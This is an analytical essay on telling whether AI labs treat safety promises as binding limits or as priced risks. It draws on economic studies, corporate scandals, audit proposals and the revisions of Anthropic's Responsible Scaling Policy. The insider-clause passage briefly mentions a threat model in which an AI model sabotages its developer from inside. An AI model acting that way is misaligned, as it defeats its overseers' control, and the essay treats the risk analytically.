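If people can come to see a rule as a price, penalizing them for breaking it might make them break it more often. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested this at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but parents sometimes came late, and a teacher had to stay with the child. The contract did not mention lateness.

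For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and kept the other four as a control group. Parents who came more than ten minutes late owed 10 shekels per child, or about $2.70, which the centre added to their monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. By comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and a parking ticket cost 75. Twelve weeks later, the centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers counted for another four weeks.

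| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–8 (fine) | Weeks 9–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine cancelled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centres after they introduced the fine, and the increase was statistically significant. Lateness did not fall when the centres withdrew the fine.

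Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot decide between them from their data. In one, parents didn't know before the fine what would happen if they were late too often, and feared that the centre might even expel their child. The fine of 10 shekels suggested that the owner would do nothing worse, and parents still believed this after the fine was removed.

The other explanation is that the charge changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher who waited as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse. The charge made waiting a service they could buy as often as they liked, and they still saw it as a service after the charge was removed. In a related experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini gave volunteers 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those who had heard no mention of payment.

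Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine would have this effect, and they expect that a large enough one would reduce lateness. They studied ten centres in one part of one city, after dropping two with incomplete records. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues turned the design into an online survey that asked people how they would behave in a similar situation. In their initial results, fines reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, and they did not find the shift in moral attitudes that the norms explanation predicts. A survey is a weaker test than a field study, because people may misjudge what they would do with a real child waiting, but these results still make it risky to assume that fines generally turn rules into prices.

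Braithwaite's *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct* raises a similar worry about companies, arguing that regulating industrial hazards through prices weakens the moral force of law. The article on contract law describes a version of this worry that doesn't depend on small sums or hurt feelings. A person who takes legal rules seriously may believe the rule is "perform or pay". She will then break a promise she would otherwise have kept, and think she has behaved properly.

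In the case of AI developers, the explanation based on information is more troubling. Nobody knows in advance how customers, staff and governments will react when a developer breaks a major safety promise, and that uncertainty may restrain even a company that cares only about profit. If the first serious breach brings only a week of bad press, every other developer will see this and have an estimate of *L*, which a later apology or stricter policy would not make them forget. This argument extrapolates from parents to companies, and large companies may already have better information than the parents did.

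### Four cases that are easy to mistake for a limit or a price

A very high price can look like a limit. Suppose a third lab puts the cost of breaking its promise at $5 billion, because it expects a scandal to drive away its best researchers. It accepts a four-week delay that costs $150 million a week, and would accept one at $1 billion a week, but it would release if the delay cost more than $1.25 billion a week. The firms that Ayres and Braithwaite describe as behaving responsibly up to some threshold may have been like this lab. In a fast-growing industry, a company may be able to afford a price this year that no launch could have covered last year, even if nobody there has become less scrupulous.

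A limit with stated exceptions can look like a price, because the company sometimes does what the rule generally forbids. Which one it is depends on the reasons the exceptions allow. Suppose a lab promises to withhold a model with weak biological safeguards "unless a public health agency asks for it during an epidemic". The lab has still ruled out its own revenue as a reason to release the model, just as the lunch promise ruled out tiredness as a reason to cancel but not the relative's emergency. An exception for delays that would cause "serious commercial harm" allows the reason the limit was meant to exclude. Exceptions that depend on what competitors do are harder to classify, since a rival's launch can affect both how much good a delay does and how much money it loses.

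A company may also be bound by a rule that it is free to revise. Legislatures amend laws, but that doesn't make the old laws mere prices. Whether the rule is a limit depends on which reasons the company accepts for changing it. If it rewrites the rule because the tests measured the wrong thing, the rule is still a limit. But if it changes the rule on Monday to save $600 million and releases the model on Tuesday, it has treated its promise as a price, even though it revised the rule first. To prevent this, a company could require a long notice period for changes, or keep the old rule for models it has already tested.

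A public goal, such as "we aim to have strong safeguards before release", gives a company a reason to act but still lets it weigh reasons against acting. The company can miss a goal without breaking its word, and can sensibly trade one goal off against another. The safety goals in Anthropic's 2026 policy are of this kind. A goal may come with a real limit, such as a promise to publish progress whether or not the results are flattering, and that promise can bind the company even though the goal does not.

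### Whether a limit should ignore every cost

Being bound does not by itself make a lab admirable, because waiting may harm people other than its shareholders. Suppose its model could find flaws in hospital software that criminals are already exploiting, and the failed safeguard concerns a remote risk. A lab that refused even to consider the hospitals would be following its rule while leaving them exposed. The rule may also be a bad one, because developers write their thresholds before they know what their models will be able to do, and the tests are crude. People who take rules seriously can be too obedient. According to the article on contract law, if the law seems to demand more than full compensation, they will keep some promises that everyone would be better off breaking.

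A careful cost-benefit analysis would avoid these mistakes if the lab could trust its numbers. But the people who estimate the $400 million work for the company that would earn the revenue. At $90 million a week, the delay costs $360 million in total, so an estimate slightly more than 10 per cent too low is enough to reverse the decision. This can happen without anyone lying, if staff check inconvenient estimates more thoroughly than convenient ones. Raz thought that exclusion could be justified partly by the labour, time and anxiety it saves, and partly by concerns about a person's motives. Both justifications apply to a tired safety team in the week before a launch.

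A company can also cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose an unsafe release has one chance in a thousand of doing $1 trillion of damage, and the company is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $100 million. If a four-week delay would cost it $200 million, it gains by releasing, even though the expected harm is five times the cost of waiting. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* notes that limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, is widely thought to encourage this kind of risk-taking.

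These arguments support excluding the company's own commercial gain, the reason most likely to distort its judgment, but not urgent harm to other people. Under a sensible limit, the lab could therefore consider the hospitals but not the $600 million. Someone with no stake in the launch would also have to decide whether an emergency was real, because a company that stands to lose $150 million a week has a strong incentive to conclude that people urgently need its product.

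## What evidence would separate a limit from a price

When waiting requires little sacrifice, a lab will wait whether it treats its safety promise as a limit or as a price. If most of a lab's promises are this easy to keep, a long record of keeping them doesn't show how the lab treats them.

Political scientists faced the same problem with treaties. In the early 1990s, several scholars noticed that states usually kept their international agreements even though hardly anyone punished violations, and concluded that enforcement mattered little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied with a story about a school board member who wants to cut the music budget. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75 per cent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras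 in both districts make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that an orchestra with less practice can play easier pieces.

States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they mostly sign ones they expect to keep. Downs and colleagues therefore looked at a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it made states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Threatening a two-period suspension is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even threatening to end the deal forever protects a cut of only about 37 per cent. Compliance with shallow treaties is therefore a poor guide to how states would behave under deep ones.

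Safety promises also differ in how much they change what a lab does. A promise to test models changes very little if the lab would have tested them anyway to please its customers.

### How much a pause should change an outsider's mind

Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be bound by its promises or to price them. The lab then delays a minor product by a week to finish its safeguard tests, as it had promised. A bound lab would do this with a probability of, say, 0.9, since even a bound lab makes mistakes. A pricing lab would do it with a probability of 0.8, because the delay costs so little. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lab is bound is now

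(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The pause has moved the outsider from 50 per cent to 53 per cent.

Now suppose the lab holds back its most important model for two months while a rival takes its customers. A bound lab would still wait with probability 0.9, but a pricing lab would wait with probability only 0.2. The same calculation puts the outsider's belief that the lab is bound at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. If the lab had released the model instead, that belief would have fallen to about 11 per cent.

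An outsider can't make up for the lack of a costly pause by collecting cheap ones, because the cheap ones aren't independent evidence. If they were, thirteen of them would count for about as much as one costly pause. But a lab that always waits when a delay costs less than $10 million will pause all thirteen times without showing what it would do when a delay costs $500 million.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), an analysis of how countries show their resolve, says that without some prior commitment, a costly signal must demand enough sacrifice to discourage imitation. A lab that treats its safety commitments as priced risks can easily imitate a one-week delay.

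A company could also provide evidence by making it difficult or impossible to break its own commitment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive advantage from AI, calls such measures "foreclosure guarantees" and contrasts them with costly signals. For instance, a company might give an independent body the legal power to block its releases. Outsiders could then read the contract instead of waiting to see whether the company keeps its commitment when doing so is expensive, although they would need to check whether the company could cancel the contract.

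### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | If the promise is a limit | If the promise is a price | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance as delays become costlier | Stays about the same | Falls | Launch dates are public, but the cost of a delay is mostly internal |
| Timing of changes to the rules | Has little to do with the next launch | Changes come just before a rule would block a launch | Published versions, plus internal test dates |
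| Decisions on unclear test results | Follow the same standard whatever the launch is worth | Favour release when a lot of money is at stake | Partly in system cards, mostly internal |
| Response to a rival's launch | None, unless the rule provides for one | The schedule or the standard shifts | Public dates, plus internal schedules |
| Objections from safety staff | Sometimes stop a valuable release | Stop only releases that are cheap to delay | Mostly internal |
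| Internal papers | Treat the rule as settled and discuss how to comply | Weigh the cost of a breach against the gain | Auditors, courts and whistleblowers |

Economists have long made the comparison in the top row for polluters, though they usually compare firms facing different expected penalties instead of different gains. Gray and Deily (1996), in *Compliance and Enforcement*, found that more enforcement of air pollution rules led to more compliance at American steel plants, as it should if firms were treating penalties as a price. They also found that regulators enforced less where plants complied more, so a simple comparison of plants could make enforcement look less effective than it was. An outsider studying AI labs would face the same problem if the most trusted labs received the least scrutiny. They would also have far fewer cases to study, because a lab makes only a few major launches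 and seldom publishes what a delay would have cost.

Rule changes are easier to study, because old versions of a policy usually survive. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, broke published policies down into individual commitments and traced 710 of them, including newly added ones, across twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what triggered a commitment or how strongly the wording bound the developer. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened, removed or relocated one. Eight of the revisions came with the developer's own account of what had changed, but a reader of those accounts would not have learned of 64 per cent of the material changes. Some accounts mentioned the general type of commitment without saying what had happened to it, and 30 per cent of changes were not mentioned at all. Readers would have missed 70 per cent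 of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

Zhu does not infer motives from these figures, and nobody else has coded the changes independently, except language models applying Zhu's rules. A developer may also have good reason to weaken a badly drafted first version. To tell whether a developer treated a commitment as a binding limit or a priced risk, a researcher would also need to know when each weakened commitment would first have blocked a model. Loosening a single clause a month before releasing the only model that would have violated it would be more suspicious than loosening ten clauses about distant dangers, which may just be tidying up.

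A company can also leave a rule in place and keep waiving it, so its written rules can make a limit look stricter than it is. In July 1985, after finding erosion in a backup seal on one of the space shuttle's booster rockets, NASA placed a constraint on later launches. The manager who had imposed the constraint then waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials who cleared Challenger to fly in January 1986 did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

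Challenger also illustrates how people under pressure make decisions when the evidence is unclear. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying at temperatures below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, but they lacked the data to prove that cold made the seals fail. According to the Online Ethics Center's account of engineer Roger Boisjoly's experience, NASA put the burden of proof on those who thought the flight was risky. Thiokol's managers, afraid of losing their position as NASA's sole supplier of the boosters, overruled their engineers.

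An outsider should therefore check whether a lab's burden of proof changes from one model to another. A lab that always demands proof of danger before it delays a model may have low standards. If it requires proof of safety before releasing minor models but proof of danger before delaying its flagship, the value of the launch is probably affecting its judgment.

A rival's launch is useful evidence because the lab doesn't choose the date, and the launch changes what the lab stands to lose by waiting without changing its model or safeguards. Suppose a lab schedules eight weeks of testing, a rival releases a similar model in week three, and the lab declares its tests complete in week five. It may have found that some tests were redundant, so an outsider would want to know which ones it dropped and whether it had made similar cuts when no rival was ahead. But if the rival has already won the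 customers, even a lab that treats its commitments as priced risks may see no point in hurrying.

A safety team that has never stopped a release is harder to interpret, because it may be powerless or it may find problems months before launch, when they are easy to fix. A dispute in which safety work threatened a lot of revenue is more revealing. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described internal papers that show such a dispute at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned advertisements from 19 per cent to 9 per cent of Meta's advertising revenue from China. After the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, weighed in, managers asked the team to pause and then disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 per cent. Meta replied that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff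 to redouble their efforts worldwide.

### What internal papers can prove

Other Meta documents from the same reporting come close to showing the calculation a company would make if it treated its rules as priced risks. In one, staff estimated that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with higher legal risk, and judged that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement". According to another, the company expected fines of up to $1 billion. The advertisements broke Meta's own standards, so the comparison concerned a rule the company had written for itself.

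According to a third paper, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of company revenue, or about $135 million in half a year. If that cap was firm, Meta had set a binding limit on how much revenue it would give up to enforce its rule. Meta's spokesman said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also denied that the company's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to, and said the documents gave a selective view.

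An estimate of fines is evidence that a firm treats its safety commitments as priced risks if the estimate reached the people who made the decision and they treated it as a reason to break a commitment. The estimate alone is not enough, because a firm that treats its commitments as binding also has lawyers who estimate liabilities and a finance department that needs to know what a delay will cost.

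Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, studied DuPont, which emitted the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades. They used thousands of internal documents from lawsuits to reconstruct the costs and benefits as its executives saw them at the time. An earlier version of the paper used the documents to rule out ignorance, bad luck and poor governance as explanations. They concluded that polluting was the rational choice for DuPont, given a reasonable estimate of its chances of being caught, even though prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. DuPont could still profit because most of that damage fell on others.

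### Mistakes that look like calculation

General Motors took more than a decade to report faulty ignition switches that it blamed for 13 deaths. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* notes that in 2005 the company failed to make a repair that would have cost 57 cents. Anton Valukas, the lawyer who led GM's internal investigation, found no evidence that any employee had made "an explicit trade-off between safety and cost", although it looks as if the company put a very low price on its customers' lives. Mary Barra, the chief executive, said that he had found "a pattern of incompetence and neglect" (Michigan Public, 2014) but no conspiracy to hide the facts (Fortune, 2014).

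Barra had a motive to prefer incompetence as the explanation, since it sounds better than a decision to let people die. Valukas left open the possibility that "tremendous cost pressure" had influenced GM. The company had also trained its engineers not to write words such as "defect" or "dangerous", and some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want a paper trail. The lack of a memo weighing lives against cents is therefore weak evidence that nobody weighed them. Valukas reached even his qualified conclusion only after interviewing 230 employees and reviewing 41 million documents.

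An outsider without that access can start with lapses that gained the lab nothing. A lab that publishes a finished report late, or runs the wrong version of a test on a model that would have passed the right one, probably made a mistake. An incompetent lab will also sometimes delay a safe model because of lost paperwork, so if every error speeds up a release, incompetence becomes a less likely explanation.

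The probabilities change if a lab might also be incompetent. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to treat its promises as binding, treat them as priced risks, or be incompetent. Suppose also that an incompetent lab breaks its promises half the time, however burdensome they are to keep, while the other two types break theirs with the probabilities implied by the earlier example.

| | Bound | Pricing | Incompetent |
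|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking a cheap promise | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Belief after the lab breaks a cheap promise | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Chance of breaking a costly promise | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Belief after the lab breaks a costly promise | 7% | 57% | 36% |

Breaking a cheap promise points to incompetence, while breaking a costly one points to pricing but leaves considerable doubt.

A lab that reports a lapse nobody else would have found is also more likely to have made an honest mistake. But a calculating firm might confess to small lapses so that people assume it isn't hiding large ones. A confession is stronger evidence if it embarrasses the lab or forces it to withdraw a product.

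### Four ways to misread the record

Companies usually announce the pauses they make and say little about the ones they reject. Suppose a lab faces five costly decisions, and outsiders hear only that it paused at least once. A bound lab would almost certainly have paused at least once. A pricing lab that pauses with a probability of 0.2 each time has a 67 per cent chance of pausing at least once, if the decisions are independent. The news should therefore raise an outsider's estimate of the probability that the lab is bound to only about 60 per cent. If the outsider could see every decision, a costly pause would justify an estimate of 82 per cent.

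A lab may pause for reasons unrelated to its promise, such as a shortage of computer chips, a model that keeps crashing or a government instruction to wait, and it can still describe the delay as caution. If there is an even chance that such a reason would have forced the costly pause anyway, the probability of seeing a pause is 0.95 for a bound lab and 0.6 for a pricing lab. The outsider's belief that the lab is bound then rises to 61 per cent. Engineering logs or correspondence with officials could show why the lab paused, but outsiders rarely see either.

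If a firm's models are still years away from its threshold, its perfect record is no evidence of how it would behave under pressure. An outsider should leave out the years in which the rule could not have blocked anything, and find out what the firm, when it set the threshold, expected its next models to be able to do. If the firm expected the threshold to matter soon and progress was slower than it thought, it didn't deliberately set a threshold that would be easy to respect.

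The people who run a company may also disagree. From 2019 to 2020, Meta's executives argued about Instagram photo filters that imitate plastic surgery. *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (The Star, 2026) reports that the policy, communications and well-being teams wanted to keep a ban on such filters while they gathered more data about harm. According to Rolling Stone India, one executive warned that a blanket ban could make the company less competitive in Asia, and Andrew Bosworth, the future chief technology officer, questioned whether there was enough evidence of harm. *Multiple Meta executives were against cosmetic beauty filters, Tennessee jury hears* (Hughes, 2026) reports that several executives opposed the filters and planned to confront Zuckerberg.

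A journalist who had obtained only one of these emails could have described Meta as principled or calculating, depending on which email it was. When leaders disagree, an outsider needs to know who made the final decision and which reasons that person accepted. A new chief executive could also start treating a binding limit as a priced risk while the written policy stayed the same.

### Getting hold of the evidence

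Outsiders can already compare versions of a policy, read system cards, and check a lab's launch dates against those of its rivals. However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that commitments were so vague that it was difficult to tell whether developers had kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that little information is public and that no standard external audit exists.

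Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, set out how an outside reviewer could check whether a developer follows its own policy. The reviewer could draw on four kinds of source:

- documents on how the company is supposed to govern itself, such as organisation charts and board minutes
- records of how it carries out its procedures, such as internal reports and approval emails
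- evidence of daily practice, such as staff interviews and message threads
- technical material, such as test results and system logs

Homewood and colleagues rate board minutes and interviews as moderately confidential, and everyday messages and test results as highly confidential, so a company is likely to be most reluctant to share some of the records that would best show how it handled an unclear result.

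They also describe three ways to grade compliance. The reviewer can grade each commitment as written, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to interpretation. Before the review, the company can turn its commitments into yes-or-no checks. "Keep the safety case accurate after release" might become "two named employees monitor it" and "staff review the threats every quarter". Or the reviewer can rate how well established the process behind each commitment is, from improvised to independently verified as among the best. With all three methods, employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or expect to profit from the launch.

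How much an auditor can find depends on access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit. The lowest takes weeks and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and its auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. The next takes months and includes release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, which could show who objected to a launch and who overruled them. It can expose negligence and gaps between policy and practice, but not sophisticated fraud. Auditors at the two highest levels would look for deliberate deception, but Brundage and colleagues did not consider these levels feasible as of January 2026. For now, an audit is therefore more likely to catch an incompetent firm than a calculating one that conceals the evidence.

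Reviewers such as METR already see some material that developers withhold from the public. But a compliance review normally establishes whether a firm followed its rule, and a firm that treats the rule as a priced risk will also follow it when delay costs little. To learn about motives, an auditor would have to compare the decision records for launches where delay would have cost little with those for launches where it would have cost a lot, and check whether the people who judged the safeguards had received the sales forecast.

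Whistleblowers and courts can reveal records that a company would never have released voluntarily. The DuPont documents and the Instagram emails came out through litigation, and KTVU's *Live updates* on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI described testimony about private messages and an executive's journal. But lawsuits often start only after somebody has been hurt, and the lawyers on each side choose which emails the jury sees.

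## Promises a developer can rewrite: Anthropic's commitment to pause

A promise is revisable if its maker can change the terms without the consent of the people who rely on it. Every frontier safety policy is revisable in this sense, so it binds the developer only until the developer amends it.

A promise to pause constrains a developer more if it is hard to amend. Suppose a model fails its safeguard tests, the repair will take three months, and the lab's board needs two months to approve a change of policy. If the lab starts the amendment when the model fails, it can launch at most one month sooner than if it had waited for the repair. If it saw the failure coming and started the amendment a year earlier, the promise doesn't delay the launch at all. An early amendment can therefore matter as much as one made the week before a launch.

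A developer's reason for amending a safety commitment determines whether the amendment is a breach or a response to something it has learned. Anthropic's first policy allowed for amendments based on what the company learned. If a model set off a warning test, the company had to pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test was too cautious, it could write a new one, but it had to amend the policy before resuming training. Amending a commitment only because it has become burdensome is closer to a breach, since people rely on commitments mainly for times when the developer would rather not keep them.

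### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could follow the matching safety procedures. It called the nearest requirements "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023), a statement for the British government, said the company was adopting the rules "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable aspect.

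Two details made this look like a binding limit. In a footnote, Anthropic stated that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A lab that planned to abandon its commitment under pressure would have little reason to save for a pause, though outsiders could not check whether Anthropic did save. The July 2026 edition does not include this financial promise among its governance commitments.

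Under the 2023 policy, the board had to approve any amendment, as it still does. Anthropic expected most amendments to be "incremental", such as a new safety level or an adjusted test. It foresaw a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments. The board could therefore change the policy in any way it liked, but the text gave readers reason to expect small changes.

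### Four editions in twenty months

| Version | Date | What happened to the commitment to pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic will pause training or delay release until it has the required safeguards |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Stays, with more flexible testing rules and a wider exception for rivals' conduct |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Stays, but Anthropic no longer has to define the next level's tests in advance |
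| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Stays, but the security standard covers fewer insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops the unilateral commitment |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | 2 April to 8 July 2026 | Anthropic adjusts thresholds and reporting duties but does not restore the commitment |

Much of version 2.0 seems to reflect lessons from experience. Anthropic explains in its changelog that testing every three months had forced its teams to favor frequent tests over good ones, so it moved to every six months, or sooner if a model's effective computing power quadrupled. It also dropped a rule that tests should trigger with a sixfold safety margin before the dangerous level, because nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably. It added a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

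The exception for rivals' conduct also became broader. GovAI notes that the first policy had only the narrow emergency clause, while the second said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 2.1 removed a more specific promise, made in 2023, to define the tests for the fourth safety level, ASL-4, before training any model that reached the third, ASL-3. Anthropic now considered this needlessly complex because dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reported the change two months later, when the company released a model under ASL-3 without having met the original requirement. Anthropic's web page of past versions did not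 highlight the change, although a marked-up copy linked there discussed it.

### The insider clause and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards active for the first time. These safeguards are meant to stop people with a basic scientific education from using a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to stop criminals from stealing the model. Anthropic had found that Opus 4 did clearly better than its previous model on some tests related to such weapons, but had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold that requires the safeguards. It described the decision to activate them as a precaution, which its policy allowed.

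A company looking for an excuse could have read the ambiguous results the other way and avoided considerable work. According to Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the safeguards required engineers to build filters into the systems that serve customers, deal with complaints when the filters blocked harmless requests, decide who deserved an exemption, and persuade partner companies to run the same filters. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on the policy, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy.

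This is the best evidence that the old policy changed what Anthropic did. It is weaker evidence that the policy was a binding limit, because the sacrifice was modest. Anthropic says it introduced the safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

Eight days before the launch, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the same standard. ASL-3 had previously required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working under the control of a very capable government. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider or any insider compromised by a state.

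Anthropic's stated reasons concerned danger, not money. For ASL-3, it mainly worried that many people would get an unfiltered model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. Few employees would be able to steal the model anyway. At the matching threshold for AI research, it worried that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

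These arguments are sensible, and Anthropic published the amendment before the launch. But it could have made all of them in October 2024, when it revised the list of attackers the standard covered, or in March 2025, when it revised the policy again. The log includes no new discovery that would explain why the change came in the week before the launch of the first model that needed the standard.

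Karnofsky recalls confusion inside Anthropic about what ASL-3 security required, which may explain the amendment, though he doesn't connect the two. Some staff thought it meant that even skilled technical employees with authorised access to a model must be unable to steal it, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met. If the stricter reading of the old text was right, the company may have been about to miss its own requirement, and the amendment solved the problem. If not, the amendment only clarified what most people already meant. Outsiders would need the security assessments from early May 2025 to know which happened.

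### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic promises to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. It now lists security strong enough to resist major governments' spies as a recommendation for the whole industry.

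GovAI noticed a less publicized change. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a positive case that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 does not require this when a model reaches that capability.

Anthropic credits the old policy with influencing other developers and lawmakers, pushing staff to develop better filters, and showing that a company could run ASL-3 safeguards in practice.

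Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite: ambiguous tests, an unfavourable political climate, and safeguards that it could not build alone. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but results like those of its biology tests were too ambiguous to make a strong case. Meanwhile the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. On safeguards, Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

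The trouble with the tests is a real discovery, and it justifies a different kind of threshold. The political change also matters, since Anthropic had hoped for government help with the hardest safeguards, though Karnofsky says the change was not recent news by 2026. The impossibility of the safeguards is a weaker reason. In its first policy, Anthropic had already warned that higher levels might require scientific breakthroughs, and had promised to pause if they didn't come in time. It later learned only that the situation it had made this promise for would probably arise.

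Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, puts more weight on how the old rules affected the company's staff. Work on ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but ASL-4 seemed so far out of reach that staff could either try long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. The rules also distorted judgment, because declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced the company to stop. GovAI accepts that this gave Anthropic an incentive to avoid such declarations, and that avoiding them could mislead the public about the danger.

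This is a good argument against thresholds with drastic consequences, but it holds only if the company would let those consequences bias its reading of the evidence. A lab that kept its commercial interest out of the decision could judge its models honestly without weakening the rule. Few organisations could do this without outside judges, and the old policy left the judgment to Anthropic.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

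Anthropic followed the required procedure when it amended its policy, so it did not violate the policy's text. The dispute is about what the company had led people to expect.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to one so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He says they also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected Habryka's account and many of the other exchanges about the rewrite in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

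One of them began when a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment, and called such criticism lazy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had only meant that it was clear about where the lines were, and had not promised that they would never move. Mowshowitz doesn't accept this defence. He thinks the plain meaning of Hubinger's reply was that the policy did commit the company.

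Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought critics had taken Hubinger's remark out of context but conceded much of the wider complaint. He wrote that the first policy's text, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgment and included himself among those responsible. But he said that no version of the policy had explained exactly what a "commitment" meant in a document that everyone expected to change.

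Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. He said Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have considered stricter regulation. Thomas replied that the policy had played some role in recruitment and had probably been used to dismiss critics. He disagreed about regulation, because he thought the policy was meant to show lawmakers rules that worked. Ó hÉigeartaigh also suspected the policy had helped attract investors, which Thomas would not discuss.

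The dates strengthen the complaint about reliance. Thomas recalled that early discussion of something like the new approach was widely accessible to staff by January 2025. Anthropic then published versions 2.1 and 2.2, which both still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Discussing the new approach did not commit Anthropic to it, and Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the rewrite only "very recently". Even so, somebody who joined in the summer of 2025 because of that public commitment did not know, as many of their new colleagues did, that a different approach had been under discussion.

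Karnofsky replies that the policy was always open to revision and that he thought of the original as a first version. He helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and says that a voluntary pause was never one of its main goals. The policies were supposed to make companies work harder on safeguards, give lawmakers practices they could later require, and build agreement about the risks, none of which needed an unbreakable promise. METR's original proposal suggested an exception for a developer whose rivals were pressing ahead dangerously, provided the developer openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

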